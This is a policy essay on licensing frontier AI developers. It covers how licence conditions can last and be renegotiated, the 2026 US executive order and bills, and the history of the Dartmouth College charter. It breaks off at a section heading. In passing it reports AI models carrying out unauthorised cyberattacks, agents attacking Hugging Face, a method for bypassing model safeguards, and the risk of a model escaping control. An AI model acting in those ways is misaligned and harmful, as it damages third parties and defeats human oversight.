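# Public licence conditions for frontier AI developers: making them last and renegotiating them

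## What a public licence condition is, and what it means for it to last

Governments often let private companies do something valuable but risky only on stated terms. A company may run a nuclear plant if it follows the regulator's safety rules, and a bank may take deposits if it holds enough capital. These duties are licence conditions, which are things the holder must do, or refrain from doing, to keep its permission. Since 2023 legislators, researchers and sometimes the companies themselves have proposed treating the developers of the most powerful artificial intelligence in a similar way. Keeping a condition in force for ten or twenty years is harder than writing it, because in that time the technology changes, governments change and the company may grow very large.

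### The vocabulary

A licence is official permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids, such as driving a car. A charter is a grant by the state that creates a corporation or gives it special powers. Many British universities exist, and can award degrees, because the Crown granted them a charter. A franchise or concession is an agreement that gives a private company the right to run a public service for a set period on set terms. The two words overlap heavily, but people tend to use "franchise" for an agreement that lets a cable company string its wires along a town's streets, and "concession" for one under which a company builds a motorway, collects the tolls for thirty years and then hands the road back.

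A licence condition is a duty or limit that the holder must meet to keep the licence. Some driving licences, for example, require the holder to wear glasses. A short-sighted driver who drives without them has broken the condition, even though nobody has yet taken the licence away. Much of the trouble with conditions comes from this gap between breaking one and facing a consequence.

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The word "frontier" took hold in policy through papers like *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). *Frontier AI Regulation* defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. (A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks.) The definition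 says "could" because many of the precautions the paper proposed apply before anyone knows whether a given model is dangerous. It leaves out narrow systems, such as one that only predicts how toxic a compound is, even if they could do serious harm. Anderljung and colleagues admitted that their wording was too imprecise for a regulator to use and that its scope would need refining over time, so the group of companies that a licence would cover will also change.

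The permission could apply to several activities. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, divides development into three stages: assembling the computing hardware, training the model and deploying it to users. In his example, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one licence to train a model there and another to release it. A state could also issue a single licence before development starts, or require a licence only for release and grant it depending on how the developer trained the model. Smith warns against rules that apply only from release, because a rival state could steal a model from a badly secured data centre during training.

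### Where the idea came from: 2023

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified before a US Senate subcommittee (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). Asked for concrete rules, he first proposed a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could "take that license away". He also wanted independent audits and safety tests that a model must pass before release. Senator Lindsey Graham compared the scheme with the licensing of nuclear plants. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, preferred an approach like the US drug regulator's, in which the developer would have to argue that benefits outweigh harms. Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed both the agency and the general approach, and wanted to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. When Senator Mazie Hirono said that she could not picture a licensing scheme for something so vast,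 Altman answered that he meant it to apply as the field approached artificial general intelligence, a loose term for systems about as capable as people across most kinds of work, and not to the models of that day.

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley turned the idea into a one-page framework that September. As published by Senator Blumenthal's office, the framework would have companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, register with an independent oversight body. Their licences would require them to maintain programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would work under strict conflict-of-interest rules. AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), an entry in a database of AI legislation, dates the framework to 7 September 2023 and lists it as an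 unenacted proposal. The idea has since returned in stronger form. One bill from late 2026, the MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

### A term, a limit, an obligation

Conditions come in three kinds, and they wear out in different ways.

A fixed term sets when the permission, or some part of the bargain, ends. AI licensing proposals have included little on this, and neither the Blumenthal-Hawley framework nor Smith's article gives the licence a length. The nearest AI example is a time limit on a benefit to developers. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would override state laws on AI development for three years. As with a fixed-term licence, the arrangement would end by default, and the states would get their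 powers back unless Congress acted. The end date means that those who want the arrangement to continue have to find a majority, rather than those who want it to stop.

A limit states what the licence holder may not do. For example, the draft SAFE AI Act would let a federal body require developers to keep within limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) rates it the strongest of the current bills. Such a limit is only as good as the measurement of capability it relies on. Smith wrote in 2024 that the science of evaluating AI was still in its infancy, and that developers were finding new abilities in models they had already released.

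An obligation states what the holder must do. The same draft would let the body require developers to maintain set levels of meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to forbid fully automated AI research. The four programmes in the Blumenthal-Hawley framework are also obligations. An obligation typically fails by becoming hollow. A developer can run a testing programme every quarter, as its licence requires, while still testing for the dangers of five years ago.

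Whether a condition is a limit or an obligation depends partly on its wording, since "release no untested model" and "test every model before release" require much the same thing. But the wording affects how an inspector would detect a breach. They would check a capability bound by measuring what the model can do, and an oversight requirement by looking for staff, records and test results.

### The two-sided commitment problem

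The state wants a licence to keep binding a company that may become too powerful to control, while the company wants the state to stay bound if the next government changes its mind.

In a hypothetical case, a developer spends $10 billion on a data centre and a training run, under conditions that should let it earn $15 billion from the model. Once it has spent the money, a new government adds conditions that cut the earnings to $6 billion. The developer will still release the model, because the $10 billion has already been spent and earning $6 billion is better than earning nothing. It loses $4 billion overall because it believed the first government. A developer that expects this will invest less, or ask for something valuable up front.

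The state can also become dependent on the developer. When it grants the licence, it can still refuse without much harm to itself. Some years later, its hospitals, tax offices and armed forces may run on that developer's models, and suspending the licence would mean switching off its own services. The developer can then ask for a lighter audit and expect to get it. Economists call both manoeuvres hold-up, in which one side uses the other's dependence to extract better terms after the other has committed itself.

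The past three years give each side some reason to worry. Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, with the other party now in power, and called prior government approval of models "disastrous" (Tech Brew, 2025). In a summary included with Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of that hearing, he also doubts the need for a federal standards institute to set AI standards. His opposition to prior approval can be consistent with his 2023 support for licensing, which he had reserved for future and more powerful systems. But a senator who had built a bill on OpenAI's support in 2023 would have lost that support within two years. By September 2026 his tone had shifted again, and he called the government's voluntary review of a forthcoming model a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

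Developers have found the government's requirements hard to predict. OpenAI had planned an open launch for its GPT-5.6 model in 2026. At the government's request it began with a limited preview for a small group of partners, and on 8 July the press reported that the administration had given it a "green light" for a broad release. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that this made government approval of frontier models a formal practice. "Formal" seems too strong for an arrangement that rested on a request, though the request did change the launch. The following month five Democratic senators wrote to the administration. Senator Gillibrand's office, in *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), called the oversight unpredictable and its standards opaque. According to Senator Warner's office (2026), the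 letter also argued that case-by-case regulation would not be enough. The senators are the administration's opponents and would be expected to object, but a company trying to plan its next release could have made much the same complaints.

Promises that are easy to change do not help with any of this. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes a voluntary accord that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chip maker Nvidia signed with President Trump in September 2026. It provides for internal and external auditors to assess safety. The public cannot count on the accord because a signatory can stop complying when compliance becomes expensive, and the companies cannot count on it because complying gives them no assurance about what the government will ask for next year.

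The opposite remedy is a promise that nobody can change. American law once came close to providing one, when the Supreme Court treated a college's charter as a contract in the Dartmouth College case of 1819. Permanent conditions would suit AI badly, because conditions drafted for today's systems may not fit later ones. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that the easiest way to decide who needs a licence was a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which the duties begin, but that the number would have to change as algorithms became more efficient. Anderljung and colleagues point out that computation alone will miss some leading models, because better data and new algorithms can also produce them. A threshold frozen in 2023 would by now exempt some models that its drafters meant to cover, and it could also keep burdening models that everyone has come to regard as harmless.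 AP notes that as recently as two years ago AI was best known for simple help with research and images, whereas current models solve long problems on their own and have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks.

Both sides could benefit from a promise that is hard to break but that they can still amend, through a process they agreed on before either had a bargaining advantage.

### Three tests of durability

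Durability is a condition's power to keep binding after its surroundings have changed. Three changes matter most here, and each gives a test.

The first is a change in the technology. If developers start building models in another way, the condition may no longer cover the activity that worried its drafters. A fixed compute threshold is poorly suited to such a change. A bill called the Ban Superintelligence Act would instead require permits for work on "advanced" AI and let a cabinet secretary adjust the meaning of "advanced" as the technology develops, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*.

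The next question is whether the condition would hold if bargaining strength shifted, so that the company could refuse it or the state could demand more. OpenAI offers a small private example. In November 2023 its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. After a struggle of several days, he was back and five of the six directors had gone. Smith takes the episode as evidence of the limits of self-regulation. The parallel is loose, because a public regulator has the law behind it and a company board does not. But the board's power was formally valid, and it still failed the first time the other side was stronger.

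The final test of whether a condition lasts is a change of government or ownership. The November 2026 elections gave the Democrats both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A president who encourages "self-policing" will therefore face a Congress in which some members want permits for training. Companies also change owners and structure. Altman assured the Senate in 2023 that a nonprofit governed OpenAI, and OpenAI reorganised in 2025. A condition that relies on a particular corporate structure, or that names one company but not its successors, can stop applying after a merger even though no one has broken it.

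The tests conflict, so a drafter cannot maximise all of them. The secretary's adjustable threshold copes well with new technology, but a later secretary could raise it until it applied to nobody. A number written into a statute is better protected from a change of secretary but goes out of date sooner. A durable condition is also not necessarily a good one, since a pointless reporting duty can survive every change of technology and government.

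### The order of the work

A government that wants licence conditions to last faces a series of choices, and the early ones narrow the later ones. It first has to decide whether to license frontier developers at all, since ordinary legislation can impose duties without making anyone ask permission. If it does, it has to choose the licence's legal form. The history of corporate charters is directly relevant to that choice because it shows how American states lost the power to alter what they had granted and how they regained it. The parties then settle what the developer receives in exchange for its duties, and who will depend on whom over time. It makes sense to write the obligations only after that, along with how long the licence runs, what happens when it ends, and how the conditions can lawfully be changed in the meantime. A company could use any lawful process for change to seek weaker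 conditions, so safeguards against self-serving renegotiation come next. Enforcement comes last, and OpenAI's 2025 agreements provide an early test of it.

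## Deciding whether to license frontier AI developers at all

In the United States, a car maker certifies for itself that a new model meets the federal safety standards and starts selling it, and the regulator can order a recall if it later finds a defect. An aircraft maker has to convince the regulator that a new airliner meets the standards before any airline may carry passengers in it. Both industries work under strict rules, but a slow or unsure regulator holds up only the airliner.

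Under a licence, frontier developers would need a regulator's approval before releasing a model, much as aircraft makers need approval for a new design. A general statute would instead treat them like car makers, with the same duties for every developer and penalties for breaking them. The choice depends on whether releasing a dangerous model would do more harm than holding back a safe one, and on whether a regulator could tell which models are dangerous.

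### The case for asking first

In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues argued for regulating frontier models because of three features. Dangerous abilities can appear without warning, sometimes after release. Developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once it is released. The abilities also spread, because others can download, steal or imitate the model. Anderljung and colleagues put standards, registration and reporting first, and treated licensing as a stronger measure that governments might also need. They noted that aviation, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking already require licences.

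These features all favour an early check. A company can switch off a model within hours if it runs on the company's own servers, but nobody can recall a model once its weights (the numbers produced by training and needed to run it) are on thousands of private computers.

Today's advocates of binding rules can also point to a record of promises. Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies gave the White House voluntary safety commitments. The leading developers also published safety frameworks, which set danger thresholds and describe what the company will do when a model reaches them. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* points out that developers with such frameworks are asking the public to trust them to choose the thresholds, measure honestly and act on the results.

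In February 2026, Anthropic removed from its Responsible Scaling Policy a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. According to *AI Safety Promises Are Changing*, a blog post by the company Quantilus, the new version relies on safety recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of goals and recurring risk reports. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stops alone, the "developers with the weakest protections" set the pace.

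That reasoning is plausible, and it is also a good argument for licensing. If a developer can't risk stopping while its rivals continue, a rule that stops all of them at once removes that risk.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington advocacy group, claims in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that all three leading developers, not just Anthropic, have retreated from their safety promises or found ways around them in the past two years. ARI gives no examples there, but they are easy to find. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework that lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, some weeks before it published a safety report on the model. Google's delay is much less serious than a deleted pledge, but no outsider could have made any of the three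 companies keep its word.

This record shows that voluntary promises are weak, but that alone doesn't justify licensing developers, because a statute could make the same promises binding. ARI wants roughly this, with federal standards, mandatory testing before a model reaches the public and penalties for failure. An advocate of licensing has to argue further that penalties would come too late.

### Incumbents, open models and feasibility

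The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out much of the case against licensing in *Licensing Is Neither Feasible nor Effective for Addressing AI Risks* (2023). They expected licensing to fail at keeping powerful models out of the wrong hands, because the know-how is widespread and training is getting cheaper. They also expected it to concentrate the industry in a few companies. If everyone then relies on the same few models, a flaw in one has widespread effects. They held to this position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which argued that society should focus on resilience, meaning defences that work even when bad actors have capable AI.

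They worry about concentration because an established company can spread the cost of lawyers, auditors and delay over billions of dollars in revenue, and a new one can't. Sam Altman, the best-known early supporter of licensing, ran the company that was then ahead, which added to the worry.

Advocates usually answer by proposing a size threshold. The FRONTIER Act, a bill now before Congress, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Student projects and small startups fall far below that. But a startup that hopes to overtake OpenAI must eventually cross the threshold, and it then faces an approval process that OpenAI already knows how to handle.

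Open models, whose weights anyone may download, are harder to license. A licence might require the holder to watch for misuse, or to withdraw a model on request. The developer of an open model can do neither, so those conditions would in effect ban open release above the threshold. Some advocates would accept that, because an open release can't be reversed. Their opponents reply that open models let outside researchers find flaws, and let people use AI without depending on a handful of companies. A legislature can treat openness separately. The FRONTIER Act gives releasing the weights as an example of a change that can call for a new risk assessment, but the bill does not forbid it.

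The two sides disagree about feasibility partly because they have different goals in mind. Narayanan and Kapoor are surely right that no national licence can keep a capability scarce forever. An American licence would not bind the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI unless they did business in the United States. But a licence could be worth having even if it only delayed the spread of a capability, for instance by giving hospitals and power companies a few months to repair their software before everyone can use a model that finds the holes. The value of that delay depends on how soon cheap imitations of frontier models appear. A check at the frontier does a lot of good if they take two years, but resilience is the better choice if they take three months.

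### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would attach duties to the company. They think that supporters of model licensing and those who would regulate only uses have both picked the wrong target. Under their approach, a developer would fall under the rules if, for example, it spent more than $1 billion in a calendar year on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI, whatever the properties of its individual models.

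Ball and Ramakrishnan start from the trouble with measuring models. SB 1047, a Californian bill, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released o1, which gets better answers by computing for longer when a user asks a question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet they think SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it.

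Even counting the operations is awkward. Someone has to decide whether to include computing used to generate artificial training data, or a failed run that the developer restarted halfway. If a covered model invents a better design and the developer uses it to train a small but powerful successor, someone also has to decide whether the successor is covered. A rule based on dangerous abilities would avoid these questions, but it would give developers a reason not to look for such abilities.

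Some dangers come from how a developer operates, not from any particular model. A developer might guard an algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to notice a saboteur on its staff. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a frontier developer is more like a bank than a drug maker, since the safety of its models depends on constant monitoring. A drug that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does afterwards, so it makes sense to approve the drug. But a bank's products can turn risky overnight if the bank's controls fail, so regulators supervise the bank.

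They consider use-based rules worse, because users can't detect that training has left a model deceptive and because the rules cover far too many people. Their example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI involved in "consequential" decisions. A small business that advertised a job on social media might have had to write both, because an algorithm would choose who saw the advertisement.

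They address two objections. The first is that a developer could split itself into several companies to stay under the spending limit. They reply that courts and bank regulators have long experience of disregarding such arrangements, and that with so few companies at the frontier, the split would be obvious. The second is that the rule would miss smaller companies if dangerous abilities became cheap to develop. They concede this and say governments would then need other measures as well, though the frontier companies would still pose risks of their own.

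This view does not settle whether to license. Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on how heavy the duties should be, and the range they describe runs from simple disclosure to the operating licences of nuclear plants. They offer a more durable answer to the question of who should be covered. The state would still have to look at individual models, because in an emergency it needs to know which one to switch off.

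### June 2026: control without written terms

In the summer of 2026 the American government came to control the release of frontier models without a licensing law. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* describes how the order would work. Security agencies would build a classified test of what models can do in cyberattacks and cyberdefence. A developer could then ask whether its unreleased model counted as "covered", give the government up to thirty days of access before release, and help choose "trusted partners" who would get the model early.

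The administration insisted that the order did not introduce licensing. Section 3(c), reproduced by the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), states that the section does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the US drug regulator, but both a May draft and the signed order ruled this out, according to Tech Policy Press. The president opens the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), by crediting America's lead partly to its refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), presents the order as a way to strengthen cyberdefence and keep the country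 ahead. Daily, Halse and colleagues (2026) report in *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* that the White House also denied on social media that it was conducting oversight of AI models.

Ten days later, Anthropic received an export control directive to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they were. The company could not reliably separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everybody. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government believed it had learned of a bypass method, presumably a way around the models' safeguards.

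The government then let a small group of approved cyberdefenders use Mythos again, and lifted the controls on 30 June. OpenAI had begun a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June, and by the end of the month had told the government who its partners were. Altman called the restriction "bad news" in a public post, and the general release had to wait for clearance, which came on 8 July. In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework the order had called for, and declined to publish it.

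The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government's steps together created a licensing regime, though no single step did. The government was setting the standard a model had to meet and deciding who got early access and when the public could use it. After what had happened to Anthropic, no developer could treat a request as optional. The think tank warns that because the rules were secret, a president could hold back one company's model while clearing one from a competitor in which his family had invested, or make one political party a trusted partner and exclude the other.

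The think tank is a critic of this administration, and part of its argument is inferred, since OpenAI has not said that it complied out of fear. Reddy gives a reason to believe the general point that doesn't depend on knowing any company's motives. The test is classified, so a developer has to come forward to find out whether its model is covered, and early access for partners is valuable enough that no company wants to be left out. He also considers the opposite outcome, in which a developer declines because it bets that the government will not escalate. That bet might have looked sensible before 12 June.

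In the government's defence, it faced models with new hacking abilities, Congress had given it no law designed for this, and it acted within days. Even the Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

I think "licensing in fact" is a fair description of the effect, but the companies got few of the benefits of a licence. In June Anthropic did not know, as a licence holder would, what it had to do to keep its permission, how long the permission would last or where to appeal. The public got no durable protection either, because there was no published condition that anyone could hold this government or the next one to.

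### What the laws and bills would do

The table compares rules in force with the main proposals as they stood in early December 2026. Its American bills and drafts are limited to those that would let the government stop a model without requiring the developer to seek approval first. By contrast, the MONITOR Act and the Ban Superintelligence Act would require approval or permits.

| Rule | Status | Permission beforehand? | Who can stop a model? | On what test? |
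|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | No. Developers notify the European Commission of the most powerful models | The Commission, which can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | Where "necessary and appropriate", for example after an evaluation raises serious concern about systemic risk |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | No. Developers publish a safety framework | ARI describes duties to publish and no power to halt | No standard of adequacy, according to ARI |
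| New York's RAISE Act | Enacted, in effect from 1 January 2027 | No. Developers register and publish a safety framework | No special power to halt; the state can penalise breaches | No standard of adequacy, according to ARI |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Bill in the House | No. Developers publish a report at or before release | The Secretary of Commerce | Present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from listed causes |
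| Anthropic's draft bill | Private draft, circulating in Congress | No. Developers test models and publish reports | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Foreseeable, near-term risk of similar size from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from control |
| ARI's framework | Proposal | No formal permission, but models must meet federal standards | Senior federal officials for 72 hours, then a court | Substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm |
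| China's generative AI rules | In force since 2023 | In practice yes, for many public services: a security assessment and a filing | The Cyberspace Administration and other regulators | Breach of rules on content, data and security |

China's system comes closest to a licence. The requirement is called a "filing", but officials test the service first, and a company can't lawfully launch a covered service until it has completed the filing. The test also differs in kind, because it covers political content as well as security.

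The FRONTIER Act would license auditors rather than developers. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the largest developers would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An auditor who found an imminent catastrophe would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce. The developer could still release a model without waiting for the auditor's approval.

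The House of Representatives' bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sets out a staged procedure for emergencies. The Secretary may first issue a provisional order, which lapses after at most 45 days. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, where the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. A final order needs a written finding and lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new one. The order binds the developer's successors and normally covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a merger or light retraining would not get around it.

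If this had been law in June, the Secretary would have had to give Anthropic at least a preliminary reason. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. But a government could try to avoid this procedure by arguing that it was acting on other grounds, such as keeping a useful tool from foreigners.

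Anthropic's draft goes further in this direction. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and only after persuading a federal judge in Washington. Anthropic has an obvious interest in such a clause, having lost its two best models for nearly three weeks, but that doesn't make the clause a bad one. It would slow the government's response, since a judge would have to rule before the model stopped. Under ARI's proposal in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, officials could halt a model at once, but the halt would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. That seems better for a real emergency, when an hour may matter, though a mistaken halt could last three days without a court's approval. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable"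 but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

None of these American proposals was law by December. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records the bill's introduction and its referral to committee on 23 July. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor, pushed in September for a committee vote and for new language on containing AI systems, after OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face. Lau and colleagues write that by 1 December Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, her Republican co-author. The original bill would block new state rules on several matters it covers. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and would add disclosure and audits for AI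 systems that help to build their successors. Unless the current Congress passes the bill before it ends in early January 2027, a sponsor will have to reintroduce it.

### Questions to answer before choosing a licence

The case for licensing depends first on whether the government could undo a mistake. For a model that runs only on the developer's servers, a quick and lawful way to switch it off may be enough, and making every release wait for permission is hard to justify. That isn't enough for an open release of weights, which nobody can reverse. A government could therefore require permission only for irreversible steps and leave the rest to a general statute. None of the seven rules in the table makes this distinction, and I'm not sure why.

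Licensing also requires a standard that someone can write down. The FRONTIER Act's auditors would ask whether benefits outweigh catastrophic risk, which is a sensible question, but there is no agreed way to answer it. A vague standard leads to arguments when an audit runs alongside release, but in a licence it lets an official delay a product for as long as he likes. Developers would again have to guess what the government wants, as they did in June.

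ARI observes that no healthy market of independent verifiers exists, so the government would have to do the examining itself at first. Even if its examiners are good, ARI expects the government to run short of capacity as the number of developers, models and types of risk grows. Under a general statute, a shortage of examiners means that some violations go unnoticed, whereas under a licence it delays approvals and creates pressure to approve submissions without reading them.

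A legislature should also ask whether it wants different terms for different companies. If every frontier developer should test, report and accept audits in the same way, a general statute is enough, and it leaves no individual deals to renegotiate. Constitutional limits on requiring permission to publish may also favour a statute. A licence makes more sense if the state means to give a company something in return, such as certification that brings legal protection, or if one developer is about to take on a role that others don't have, such as running a public service. The state is then negotiating with a particular company, and it needs to know whether it can change the terms later.

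## How charters came to be contracts, and how states recovered the power to change them

In 1819 the US Supreme Court ruled that New Hampshire could not rewrite a charter that George III had granted fifty years earlier. The Court treated the charter as a contract, so a company with a state charter could now resist changes to its terms. State governments spent much of the next century recovering the power to make such changes. Their methods, and the limits that courts placed on them, still determine how far a state can alter what it has promised a company.

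The decision rested on the Contracts Clause, which forbids states to pass any law "impairing the obligation of contracts". Center for the Study of Federalism's *Contract Clause* (2006) traces the clause to the years after the Revolution, when state legislatures kept passing laws that made debts harder to collect. But its wording covers contracts of every type, as Heritage Foundation's *Obligation of Contract* points out.

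### Dartmouth College v. Woodward

Eleazar Wheelock, a Connecticut minister, started a charity school for Native American children in about 1754 and paid for it himself. His agent later raised money in England, and landowners in western New Hampshire offered land if he would establish the school there. In 1769 Wheelock obtained a royal charter. The jury's findings in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Trustees of Dartmouth College v. Woodward* set it out at length. The charter created a corporation of twelve trustees, "and no more", who would hold the college's property, govern it and fill vacancies among themselves for ever.

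The trustees sided with the Federalist party. When the Jeffersonian Republicans took over the state government in 1816, they set out to control the college, according to Gillman, Graber and Whittington in *Trustees of Dartmouth College v. Woodward*. An act passed that June renamed the college Dartmouth University and raised the number of trustees to twenty-one, with the governor and his council choosing the extra nine. The act also created a board of twenty-five overseers who could veto appointments, salaries and new buildings.

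The old trustees voted in August to refuse the act. Too few of the new trustees and overseers turned up to hold a valid meeting, so in December the legislature relaxed the attendance rules. It also set a $500 penalty for anyone who acted as an officer of the university except under the new acts. William Woodward, the college's treasurer, sided with the state and kept the records, account books and seal. The old trustees sued him in February 1817 to recover them and lost in the state's highest court.

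The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that judgment in *Dartmouth College v. Woodward*. Chief Justice John Marshall reasoned that Wheelock and his donors had given their property because the Crown promised that a permanent corporation would look after it, and that the Crown had received a college it wanted. To Marshall this was plainly a contract. The government had granted the charter in exchange for the benefit to the public, and he saw no reason why it should later ask for more.

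New Hampshire's lawyers replied that if every arrangement a government made counted as a contract, no legislature could reform its own institutions or change its divorce law. Marshall agreed that the Contracts Clause did not stop states from changing public institutions, so he had to decide whether Dartmouth was one. He decided that it was private, because private donors had paid for it and teaching young people does not make a professor a public official.

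The charter did not make the college public either. Marshall called a corporation an "artificial being" that exists only in law, but he argued that being created by law doesn't make it an arm of the state, any more than being allowed to live for ever would make a teacher an official. Although the "artificial being" passage plays a fairly small part in his argument, corporate law scholars have given it almost magical importance, as *What Was the Dartmouth College Case Really About* (2021) complains.

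Marshall had more difficulty with the objection that it was unclear whom the acts had injured. The donors had given their property away, the students came and went, and the trustees had no personal money at stake. He answered that the corporation represented all of these people. The donors had wanted a body that would keep carrying out their wishes after they died, and the corporation could defend those wishes in court.

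Marshall held that the Revolution had not cancelled anyone's contracts, and that New Hampshire had inherited the Crown's obligations along with its powers. In Britain, Parliament could have annulled the charter, but the Constitution stopped a state legislature from doing so. Edmund Burke had argued in 1783 that Parliament could take back the East India Company's powers if the company abused them. The 1816 acts moved control of the college from the trustees to the governor's appointees. Marshall accepted that this change might be good for Dartmouth but held that it still broke the contract.

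An encyclopedia entry, *Dartmouth College v. Woodward 4 Wheaton 518 (1819)*, accuses him of misstating the charter's history at every step to make the college look purely private. He wrote that its funds came entirely from private donations, but the jury had found that it held valuable land granted by Vermont in 1785 and by New Hampshire in 1789 and 1807. In his defence, he was describing the college as its charter showed it in 1769. Still, a test based on whose money founded an institution is harder to apply when public and private money mix, as they would at an AI developer with subsidised data centres and large government contracts.

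The case concerned a charity, and Marshall relied heavily on the wishes of donors in his reasoning. The Court soon extended the rule to a bank and a bridge company. According to Chan Robles' *Constitution of the USA*, it did so without discussing whether a business deserved the same treatment.

### Story's sentence and the reserved power

In a separate opinion agreeing with Marshall, Justice Joseph Story said that a legislature could keep the authority to change a charter, but that this authority "must be reserved in the grant". *Joseph Story and the Dartmouth College Case* gives Story a critical part in turning the dispute into a foundation for protecting corporate property from the states, though he also told the states how to avoid that restriction.

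The device works because it is consistent with Marshall's premise that a charter is a contract. If the contract allows the legislature to amend it, an amendment carries out the contract and doesn't impair it. A company that takes a charter on those terms agrees to future changes without knowing what they will be.

Legislatures could put the reservation in three places, which Wharton describes in *Constitutional Limitation As To Impairing Part 3*. The simplest was the individual charter, but then someone had to remember to include the reservation every time, and a company with allies in the legislature could ask for a charter without it.

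A general law avoided this by covering all later charters at once. The U.S. Supreme Court described one state's act of February 1846, which made every future corporate charter subject to alteration, suspension and repeal. But a general law is only a statute, so a later legislature can promise a favoured company that the state won't use the power. Some companies in that state evidently held promises it couldn't revoke, because its 1862 tax law spared those with an express exemption under an "irrepealable contract".

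A state constitution was the safest place to reserve the power to change charters, since an ordinary legislature can't waive a constitutional provision. South Dakota's constitution lets the legislature change or annul a charter that it considers harmful to citizens (South Dakota Legislature, *Legislature's power to alter, revise, or annul corporate charters*). Oklahoma's covers franchises as well as charters (Justia, *Section IX-47*). This matters because a company can hold a right to run a public service without holding a special charter.

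States took up Story's suggestion so quickly that unchangeable charters "had little practical chance to develop", according to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong. That is true of later charters, but it understates the problem with early ones. South Dakota's clause covers future charters and existing ones that were already revocable. It excludes existing charters that were not revocable, because adding a reservation afterwards would change the contract in the way Dartmouth College forbids. A state that issued its first AI licences as contracts without reserving the power to change them would have the same problem, probably with its largest developers.

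### How far a reserved power reaches

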